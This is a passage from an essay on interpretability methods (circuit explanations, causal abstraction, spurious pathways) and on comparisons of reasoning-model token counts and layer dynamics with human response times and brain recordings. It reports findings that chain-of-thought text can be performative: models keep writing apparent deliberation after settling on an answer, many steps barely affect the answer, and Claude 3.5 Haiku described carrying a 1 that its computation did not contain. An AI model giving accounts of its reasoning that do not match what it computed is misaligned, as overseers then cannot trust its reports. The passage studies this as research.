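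To get from the list to an algorithm, researchers have to say what each head's activity stands for, what the head does with it, and which later heads use the result. They also need a mapping, a rule for translating the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, such as which activations count as "John occurs twice". Most of the difficulties below come from the choice of mapping.

### Many explanations of a tiny network

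Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough for an extensive search. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

There is more than one algorithm for XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either is true. Their answers always agree, but their intermediate states don't:

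| Inputs | At least one? Both? | Only the first? Only the second? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running each possible subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but a single neuron may allow several readings. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table. It computes "at least one" if any output above 0.5 counts as "on", but "both" if the threshold is 1.5. Each neuron's reading had to be consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed into it, but the 85 circuits still had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average.

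They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could play the role of each intermediate variable. They tested the candidate mappings with interchange interventions and found 159 that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

The researchers repeated both searches with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after about four gates.

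These counts exaggerate the uncertainty about algorithms. They treat two circuits as different if they differ by a single connection, and they count one algorithm twice if it fits in two places. The function also has only four possible inputs, so the tests have few cases that could rule out a candidate. However, two different algorithms passed every swap in the same network, and this more important result doesn't depend on the size of the counts.

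Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but someone who asks whether a network adds the way a person does needs to know which algorithm it runs.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

Larger models also contain many circuits for the same task, but these may not implement different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one that mixed all four bands, and searched for a circuit three times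 for each model and word set.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger, but these differences don't establish that the models copy rare words in a different way. Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and interchange interventions indicated that internal states from different bands were interchangeable. Even repeated searches within a single band returned different circuits.

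These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these transformers, the same tests did find circuits that computed different things.

An automatic search therefore seems to return one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and finding two different sets is poor evidence for two algorithms. The experiment shows that one circuit can replace another, but it leaves open which steps make up their shared algorithm.

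### Any network, any algorithm

Causal abstraction requires matched interventions to have matched effects, but Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network can meet this requirement for almost any algorithm if we put no limits on the mapping. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
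3. Every possible answer can result from some state of each layer.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that computes the same function as the network can be mapped to the network so that it passes every interchange intervention.

The mapping can achieve this because it can be as complicated as necessary. Suppose a network outputs 95 for 36 + 59 without ever computing a carry. Its state still identifies the two numbers, so a mapping can compute the carry of 1 from them and label the state accordingly. If we then swap in a carry of 0, the mapping has to translate the result back into a state of the network, and it can be defined to return one that produces 85. The network then appears to compute a carry that only the mapping computes.

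Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task that GPT-2 small's name circuit performs. The candidate algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name. The most flexible mappings, which were small neural networks, matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though these models have random weights and can't do the task. The experiment therefore goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

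The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout training, and even before it began. A linear mapping, which can only form weighted sums of activations, scored nearly 100% only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly, so it is in a different physical state at each of four successive moments. If we number those states 1 to 4 and define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery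 of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its moving molecules had the same structure as the program.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a mapping must also hold for inputs the object could have received but didn't, and must assign each part of the program's state to a separate part of the object. Putnam's mapping for the rock meets neither requirement. But Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument, because its mappings satisfy requirements of this kind. An interchange intervention tests what would have happened if an intermediate state had been different.

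The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program, because it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. In Pylyshyn's terms, these algorithms are weakly equivalent to the network. So with unrestricted mappings, causal abstraction can't establish anything beyond weak equivalence, which researchers could establish without looking inside the network.

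### Restricting the mapping

The most common way to avoid this result is to allow only linear mappings. This may seem to assume the answer, because researchers who look only for linear representations won't discover that a network uses another kind. Some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues know of no case of a pretrained large language model representing a variable this way. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust linear mappings because their scores followed the model's performance, but they admit they could not justify this formally.

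The design of a transformer provides a better justification. Apart from some rescaling, every attention head and MLP starts by taking weighted sums of what is in the residual stream, so it can read a linearly represented carry directly. If recovering the carry takes a long series of non-linear steps, later parts of the network would have to perform those steps before they could use it. Pylyshyn's idea of functional architecture supports the same restriction, since a mapping should not do in one step what the network could do only in many. This justification doesn't depend on which algorithm is being tested, so it isn't circular, but the restriction could still exclude some representations that the network uses.

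### Predicting new cases

Researchers can also rule out contrived mappings by testing them on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. But such mappings had passed on new sentences when the names were familiar, so the result depends on how much the new inputs differ from those used for fitting.

Geiger and colleagues take the more radical position that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem covers, because the mapping would in principle let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they think most of these algorithms lack explanatory value. A good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training.

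They illustrate this with a task in which a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the pairs match. They match if the shapes and the facial expressions are both the same or both different. Suppose a child succeeds, and we think she compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. We should expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that applied the same approach to language models. Variables located with linear mappings helped predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

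This is a fair test, because it can fail and researchers can apply it without already knowing the right algorithm. But it only partly solves the problem. The two algorithms for XOR give the same answer to every input, as do column addition and counting up, so comparing answers on new inputs cannot distinguish the algorithms in either pair. Researchers would have to predict what happens when they swap intermediate states on new inputs, and those predictions again depend on a mapping. Geiger and colleagues expect algorithms to generalise when their variables correspond to parts "native" to how the system works. It is hard to see how researchers could identify such parts without relying on their success in prediction.

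### Spurious pathways

Linear mappings can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that such a mapping can connect two normally unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes between inputs and another that changes the output.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose the network's state contains a number d, which is 1 if a sum needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but no later part of the network uses it. Another number, s, is normally 0. If s falls below −1, the answer drops by 10, and if s rises above 1, the answer goes up by 10. A linear mapping can describe the same state with two new variables:

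u = d and v = s − d

For 27 + 64, d is 1 and s is 0, so u = 1 and v = −1. For 18 + 11, d is −1, so u = −1. We replace the first sum's u with the second sum's u and leave v unchanged. Since s = v + u, s becomes −2, and the network outputs 81 instead of 91. We would expect the same result if u were the carry and we had removed it, yet d never affects s when the network runs normally.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a mapping of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They could not locate a carry in this model with the usual linear mappings, which only rotate the activations, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping gave them one that passed the swap test well. When they removed the two directions this mapping used, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after they removed two random directions. This is not conclusive, because other parts of the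 network might have compensated. But they could also link the same carry signal to changes in the answer other than 10, which makes it much less plausible that they had found a real carry.

A similar mapping in a Pythia model linked the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb. Swapping in the state from a sentence about a woman made the model favour plural verbs such as "are" over singular ones such as "is". English has no such rule, and a model doesn't need it to handle grammatical agreement well.

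These results show that a network can pass the swap test for a carry without using one, though they don't rule out that Llama sometimes computes a carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest detecting such spurious cases by comparing the direction that distinguishes the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two could line up when they tested a genuine dependency, between subject number and verb number, but were at right angles in the spurious cases.

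### Dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that did not correct for the large number of comparisons found apparent brain activity in response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results for neural networks. In one example, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe could still predict to some extent from its activations whether a review was positive.

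The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the original scores higher than all of 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This control would have caught the problem with the flexible mappings for the name task, because they also scored 100% on untrained models. It gives some support to linear mappings, which did worse on untrained models. It is less likely to detect spurious pathways like the one between gender and verb number, because those depend on directions a network learns in training.

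Comparing a trained network with randomised copies also doesn't help researchers choose between two algorithms that both fit it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even someone who believes that each network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and recommends more targeted interventions. Researchers can get such evidence when they have specific rival algorithms in mind. For example, measurements could separate clock from pizza networks because the two algorithms would give different results. Such an experiment can rule out an algorithm, but it doesn't show that the remaining one is better than alternatives nobody tested.

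### Lessons from a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They simulated the chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so the result does not show that they are specialised for that game. The activity of a few transistors also closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but this correlation did not explain how the chip worked.

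*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* uses this study to argue that researchers should make more use of language models' natural input, text. But Jonas and Kording mainly looked for correlations and removed single parts. They did not propose an algorithm and test it by swapping intermediate states between runs, so their result is only weak evidence about whether that method would have worked. It is more relevant to ablation, because a head that matters for one task and not for another may be doing something more general, as the shared heads in the name and colour tasks seem to.

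The chip also illustrates the dispute over levels. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a program that the chip reads from memory, so even a perfect description of the transistors would not include them. A language model's weights contain both the basic operations and whatever procedures it has learned, so the two are harder to tell apart.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so searching them for a circuit requires a shortcut that avoids checking each one. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of the problem have no general shortcut, assuming that some standard conjectures in computer science are true. For example, no efficient method can always find the smallest circuit that preserves a network's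 behaviour, even in a plain MLP. Many versions remain hard even when an approximate answer would do, although some less demanding searches are feasible.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. But they help explain why practical methods rely on shortcuts without guarantees, and the 75 circuits from the Pythia models show how much the results of such methods can vary. When researchers call a circuit in a large model minimal, they usually know only that their method found nothing smaller.

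## Do networks have complexity profiles that match people's?

Sternberg could infer that his students were scanning a list in memory because they took longer to respond when the list was longer. A transformer that answers with a single token gives no such evidence, because it runs every input through the same number of layers and so its time profile is flat. A longer text requires more arithmetic in the attention heads, but they do it in parallel within each layer, so the number of successive steps stays the same. The sums 47 + 21 and 47 + 38 have the same length and take a model the same amount of computation, whereas a person who counts up in tens and ones takes longer on the second.

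If we applied complexity equivalence strictly, it would rule out any match between a one-token answer and an answer that people reach by counting or scanning. But this would tell us little, because the network's design makes its profile flat whether it has the answer by its second layer or only by its last. The Sokoban network could gain processing time by walking in circles, but a standard transformer can't add layers for a harder problem. A model with 48 layers can do at most 48 layers of computation in sequence before the next token, however many digits it has to compare.

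The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers varies with the problem, and so does the layer at which the answer stabilizes in a single forward pass. Researchers have compared both with human response times.

### Tokens and seconds

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, and each token requires another forward pass. If a model with 60 layers writes 200 tokens before answering, about 12,000 layers run one after another instead of 60. Developers train such models partly by rewarding right answers, so the models can learn to write more when it helps.

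In *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems. They timed the people but counted the model's tokens, because the model's speed depends mostly on the computer it runs on (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

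Within each task, problems that took people longer tended to produce longer chains of thought. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. At a correlation of 0.57, a straight line through the data accounts for about a third of the variance. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both. De Varda's team found similar patterns in five other open models.

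The 0.97 figure comes from task averages, so it rests on only a handful of points. Averaging can also greatly raise a correlation. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two made-up social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. For individual decisions, response time and trace length correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. Averaging the decisions for each combination of offensive terms raised the correlations to between 0.85 and 0.93.

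Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a model's trace length follows a problem's difficulty perfectly, and people's times depend on difficulty plus random variation with 24 times the variance. The correlation for single decisions is then

1/√(1 + 24) = 0.20

If we average 100 decisions of each kind, the random part shrinks to 0.24 and the correlation becomes

1/√(1 + 0.24) = 0.90

The higher figure shows that the kinds of problem that take people more work also take models more work. But an algorithm runs each time a person or model solves a problem, and the figure gives little evidence about what happens on any one of those occasions.

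Researchers have compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training, to test whether that training produces the match. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the ARC data that de Varda's team had released. Trace length correlated with human times at 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and at −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 solved under 5% of these puzzles, so its traces may have contained little useful work that could grow longer on harder puzzles.

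The difference was less clear in a task that DeepSeek-V3 could do. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people short stories with the middle missing and asked them to choose the more plausible of two explanations. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose this task because a problem's form doesn't show how hard it is. With syllogisms, a model could learn that some types are usually hard and write more when given one.

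Longer stories take longer to read, and story length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. After controlling for length, the correlations between token counts and response times for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 160 stories. The same stories were also hard for both the models and people. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on stories it got wrong.

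### The dispute over what token counts measure

The study by de Varda and colleagues appeared in the journal PNAS, which published three critical letters in 2026 and a reply to each in the same issue.

Marin Dujmović objected in January that similar patterns of behaviour don't establish a shared mechanism. He used the analogy of a bird and a car, which would both take longer over a longer route even though one flaps its wings and the other turns its wheels. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had reported an empirical regularity that needs explaining, and had not claimed a shared algorithm. Hu and Wang describe them as placing the match at the rational level. If work uses up resources and right answers are worth having, any sensible system will do more work on problems that need it, whatever algorithm it uses.

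This reply leaves room for the difference that matters most when comparing algorithms. Two systems that both use more computation on harder problems could still solve them in completely different ways, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild do when they add 36 and 59 to get 95.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (March 2026) tested the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They varied the length of its chain of thought on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it. On five of the six, this hardly changed the model's accuracy. The model also wrote about as many tokens for sums of one-digit numbers as for sums of two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models have learned from training examples in which harder problems come with longer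 solutions, and imitate the length without needing it.

Their result is a problem for treating the number of tokens as a count of necessary steps. It does not show that the model makes no use of the steps it does write. A pupil who can add 36 and 59 in her head may still add them in columns when her teacher asks to see her working, and taking away the paper changes her method more than her accuracy. Likewise, a model that answers correctly with and without a chain of thought may have two procedures, only one of which has a complexity profile that can be measured in tokens.

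De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and get longer along the main dimensions of difficulty. They attribute a long trace for "2 + 2" to a minimum length that the model writes even for trivial problems.

There is also some evidence that imitation alone doesn't produce the match. R1's training included rewards for right answers as well as worked examples. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qı̄ng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied distilled models, which learn by copying a reasoning model's traces. The average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the teacher models to 0.34 in the students. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough, the students' correlation should have stayed closer to the teachers'.

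In the third letter, written in April, Yueqing Hu argued that a chain of thought may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model continue without recording how it finds the answer. De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of a chain of thought can indicate how much work a problem takes even if its content is inaccurate. They had already noticed that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and they compared them to people's spoken reports, which are also imperfect.

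That is a fair defence of length as a measure if the model is still working on the problem while it writes, but sometimes it doesn't seem to be. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to track which answer two large open models favoured at each point in their chains of thought. The activations often indicated an answer while the text still read like deliberation, especially early on and on easier tasks. But phrases such as "Wait" tended to appear when the model was actually uncertain. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had very little causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

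Tokens that a model writes after settling on an answer are a bit like the time a person spends writing the answer down. Sternberg could separate the time people took to give an answer from the time they took to scan the list, because giving an answer took the same time for every list and so affected only the intercept. In a chain of thought, the number of tokens written after the model settles on an answer may vary from problem to problem. Researchers could instead count tokens only until a probe first detects a stable answer, although a probe shows only that the information is present.

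### Effort settings and carrying

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested the match themselves. They ran two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. Within tasks, the correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting. They concluded that reasoning training determines how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting doesn't change this.

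The setting is a weak test, however, because it barely changed the length of the traces. In arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens on the high setting as on the low one. Hu and Wang say in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the traces did not change, which applies to much of their result. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful because each varies only one source of difficulty. They compared subtraction with addition, sums with and without a carry, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. Each comparison used problems in digits and problems in words. The models wrote longer traces for the harder problems in 47 of 48 cases. Those cases include only about 16 separate comparisons, because each was counted at three effort settings and the traces were nearly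 the same at each. The results still overwhelmingly show longer traces for harder problems.

The comparison of one-digit and two-digit numbers seems to contradict Vankov and colleagues, who found similar token counts using 12 problems. Both findings can be true if the model writes only slightly more for longer numbers. Its profile would then rise with number length, as people's does, but have a different shape.

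Carrying gave a more specific match. People were reliably slower on problems with a carry when the numbers were written as digits, but not when they were written as words. The larger model also wrote reliably more on digit problems with a carry, at every effort setting, while the smaller one did not. Hu and Wang argue that a general tendency to write more on hard problems could hardly produce such a detailed pattern.

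But a model might use more tokens on sums with carries because it imitates schoolbook solutions, where a carry takes an extra line of working. The pattern would then come from the training text, much as the pattern in Pylyshyn's Morse code example comes from a spelling rule. The extra tokens would be evidence of column addition if the model uses the carry it has written to work out the next digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 that its circuit for 36 + 59 did not contain, so the text alone can't show whether a model does this. A more direct test would be to change the written carry and see whether the next digit changes.

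*Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) provides better evidence that length can depend on the number of steps. Lee et al. used problems that a simple machine can solve by moving from state to state, and looked for the length of reasoning at which a model was most likely to be right. This length grew with the number of moves the machine had to make, but not with the number of states it had to choose from. It therefore reflected how long the procedure ran, which is what a complexity profile should measure. But models do not always write as much as works best.

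Another test is whether the times for the parts of a task add up to the time for the whole, as Donders assumed for a task's stages. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study that compared single tasks with combinations of them. Thinking length rose with difficulty in most of the ten models, but no model's thinking length for a combined task matched the sum for its parts. A model that solved one part and then the other at a steady rate should have come close to that sum.

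### When people give up

People and models might find the same problems hard but respond to them differently. Correlations across problems can't show this difference, so Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On ARC puzzles, people who solved a puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed the same one. Reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, producing longer traces when they failed. The ratio of time on successes to time on failures was about half as large for models as for people. This difference may arise because some people gave up early, though others seem to have kept working and still failed. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

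In intuitive reasoning, too, the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones on the same problem, by about 39%. People again spent slightly longer when they succeeded, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

The result for relational reasoning depends on the analysis. When Wang analysed people and models separately, both took longer on successful attempts. When he analysed them together on the problems they shared, the models again took longer on failures. Each model made only five to eight mistakes, so this task can't support a firm conclusion.

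The data also contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't, after adjusting for how much each usually writes. Repeated attempts by a single model would be a better test. The tendency to write more when wrong may not come from reasoning training, because DeepSeek-V3 also showed it on relational problems.

Even so, the ARC result is the clearest mismatch in this literature, and it concerns when to stop searching. Sternberg treated a scan that stops at a match and one that continues to the end as different algorithms, although both make the same comparisons. Similarly, a person and a model might try similar ideas on a puzzle but give up at different points. People can also stop because of boredom or low pay, so part of the human pattern may reflect motivation.

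### The layer where an answer settles

Token counts apply only to models that write out their reasoning. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) studied how a one-token answer develops from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into probabilities as if that layer were the last.

For the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before they settle on Springfield. At each layer, the researchers took the logarithm of the probability of the right answer and subtracted that of the tempting wrong one. In a made-up network with six layers, the results might be:

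| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield minus Chicago | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer, Springfield, stays ahead from layer 4 onwards, so the time to decision is 4. Chicago's largest lead was 2, at layer 2, and Springfield finished ahead, so the "change of mind" score is 2. If Springfield had led at every layer, the score would be 0.

The study covered 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision transformers. It used six domains: recalling capitals, recognising capitals, classifying animals, matching a person's gender to a cue that conflicts with a stereotype, judging syllogisms, and identifying objects in distorted images. The models generally settled on an answer later when there was a tempting wrong answer, such as calling a whale a fish. They also switched between answers more in these cases, except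 on the gender and syllogism tasks.

Model size affected how the models processed a question as well as what they answered. On questions about capitals where another city was a tempting wrong answer, the smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured it in the middle layers and then switched to the right one, while Llama 3.1 405B favoured the right city throughout. Only OLMo-2 13B resembles a person who thinks of Chicago before Springfield when asked for the capital of Illinois.

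In a second experiment, Hu, Lepori and Franke asked whether these and other layer-by-layer measures predict human behaviour, including accuracy, response times, corrections while typing, and the path of the mouse towards an answer. An answer that finishes far ahead has often been ahead for many layers, so the layer measures could simply reflect how confident the model is at the end. The researchers therefore tested whether these measures improved predictions beyond measures taken from the final layer, and found that they did. According to The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds*, confidence added up across the layers was the best predictor of people's accuracy and response times on syllogisms.

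This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, but the index may register an answer later than the network settles on it. The logit lens decodes intermediate states with weights meant for the last layer, so it may miss an answer that the network already holds in a different form. A second method that corrects for such differences gave similar results in the models where the researchers could use it. The settling layer also measures only how early an answer emerges, not how much computation the network does, because the remaining layers run anyway.

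### Correlations and complexity equivalence

Most of these studies report a correlation, which is much weaker than complexity equivalence. If one system needs n steps for a problem with n parts and another needs n², their step counts still correlate at 0.98 across problems with one to six parts.

The usual practice of taking logarithms makes this worse. Hu and Wang and Arthur all correlate the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of the response time. Since

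log(n²) = 2 log n

the correlation between the two systems is then exactly 1. A correlation between logarithms therefore can't distinguish growth in proportion to the input from growth with its square. The slope of the fitted line can, because it would be 2 instead of 1, so researchers should report slopes as well.

It is also unclear what counts as a step. By Pylyshyn's standard, a forward pass isn't a basic operation, because circuit research has found many intermediate states within a single pass. Within a chain of thought, it does come close to meeting his condition for treating several steps as one operation, since every token passes through the same number of layers. But one token may complete a sum while the next is only the word "so". Two traces of 100 tokens can therefore contain very different amounts of progress.

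Under Pylyshyn's criterion, a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match. The longer traces on failed ARC puzzles are therefore stronger evidence against people and models sharing a procedure than the correlations across problems are for it. But this holds only if tokens measure a model's steps and seconds measure a person's, and evidence that models keep writing after they have settled on an answer gives reason to doubt that tokens do.

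Sternberg's experiment was more informative than a correlation because he varied a single quantity over six values and measured how much longer people took with each extra digit. Hu and Wang came closest to this with their arithmetic problems, but each of their comparisons had only two levels, such as two numbers against three. Two levels aren't enough to distinguish a straight line from a steep curve. Giving people and a reasoning model sums of two to ten numbers would show whether each additional number increases the work by the same proportion for both.

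## What can be learned about the algorithm on the human side?

Timing people on longer sums would give a more exact complexity profile, but nobody could confirm the steps it suggested by observing those steps directly. Researchers can read the activations of GPT-2 small, but they can access almost none of the neurons in a human brain. They can usually record from single neurons only when a patient needs electrodes for medical reasons, and then doctors decide where the electrodes go.

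### Neurons that respond to "add"

In *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) recorded from 585 neurons in nine patients doing simple arithmetic. The patients saw a number from 1 to 5, then an instruction to add or subtract, then a number from 0 to 5, with a short pause after each. The numbers were digits or groups of dots, and the instruction was a sign or a German word. The patients got 98.5% of the answers right.

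All the neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is best known for its role in memory. In the pause after the instruction, 35 of them (6%) fired at different rates for addition and subtraction. A classifier trained on the activity of the hippocampal neurons identified the operation correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did nearly as well when Kutter and colleagues trained it on the words and tested it on the signs, or the reverse. These neurons therefore carry information about the operation itself, not just the look of a plus sign.

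The code's stability over time also differed between brain regions. A classifier trained on hippocampal activity at one moment still worked later in the trial, whereas one trained on activity in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex worked only around the moment it was trained on. Kutter and colleagues suggest that the parahippocampal cortex briefly stores the instruction while the hippocampus does the calculation.

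The second half of that suggestion goes well beyond the data. Nobody can start the calculation before the second number appears, and by then the share of single neurons that distinguished addition from subtraction had fallen to chance, although the hippocampal neurons as a group still distinguished them. The recordings show that people keep in mind that they have to add, but they don't show any step of the addition. The classifiers have the same limits as probes of a network, and Kutter and colleagues call for experiments that disturb the neural activity.

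Other recordings concern how people represent numbers. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (2018) reports that separate groups of neurons respond to quantities of dots and to numerals. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, found neurons that respond to zero, shown as an empty set or as a digit. But Nieder, a neuroscientist who took part in much of this work, concludes in the review *The Calculating Brain* (2025) that researchers have yet to explore how neurons transform numbers during a calculation.

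### The order in which regions become active

Larger electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons and cover more of the brain. *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations* (Kalinova, Kerkova and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 1,518 channels in 20 patients who judged whether sums such as 8 − 3 + 2 = 6, shown one symbol at a time, were correct. The patients only had to recognise the first number, but the second and third also required calculation. After the first number, activity peaked in visual areas and then in parietal areas, towards the top and back of the brain. After the second and third numbers, it then peaked in frontal areas as well.

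That order does not identify an algorithm, because column addition and counting up both begin with seeing the digits and could both produce it. The frontal activity could also come from attention or from holding the sum in memory, as Kalinova and colleagues point out. The activity is also widespread, not confined to a few places that might form a small circuit. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of successive activations across the human brain*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Sava-Segal and colleagues recorded from 10,076 sites in 85 people doing arithmetic and found that activity changed at almost half of them.

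Brain scans have come closer to detecting an intermediate state of a calculation. In a task described by Nieder, people saw groups of dots and multiplied or divided the quantities in their heads. Researchers could detect the result, which never appeared on the screen, in patterns of activity in parietal and frontal regions. According to *Human brain representations of internally generated outcomes of approximate calculation*, one parietal region may use the same code for quantities that people see and those they calculate, although the evidence for this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a shared code, the algorithm could use one result in the next step without converting it.

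### Damage and stimulation

Brain damage can show which abilities depend on separate parts. Nieder describes a patient who could no longer recall simple products such as 4 × 9 but could work out the answer as 9 × 2 + 9 × 2. Another patient, with dementia, still knew the basic facts of addition, subtraction and multiplication but had severe difficulty with multi-digit sums. A third could solve some simple problems but could not say what 9 + 13 is after being told that 13 + 9 is 22.

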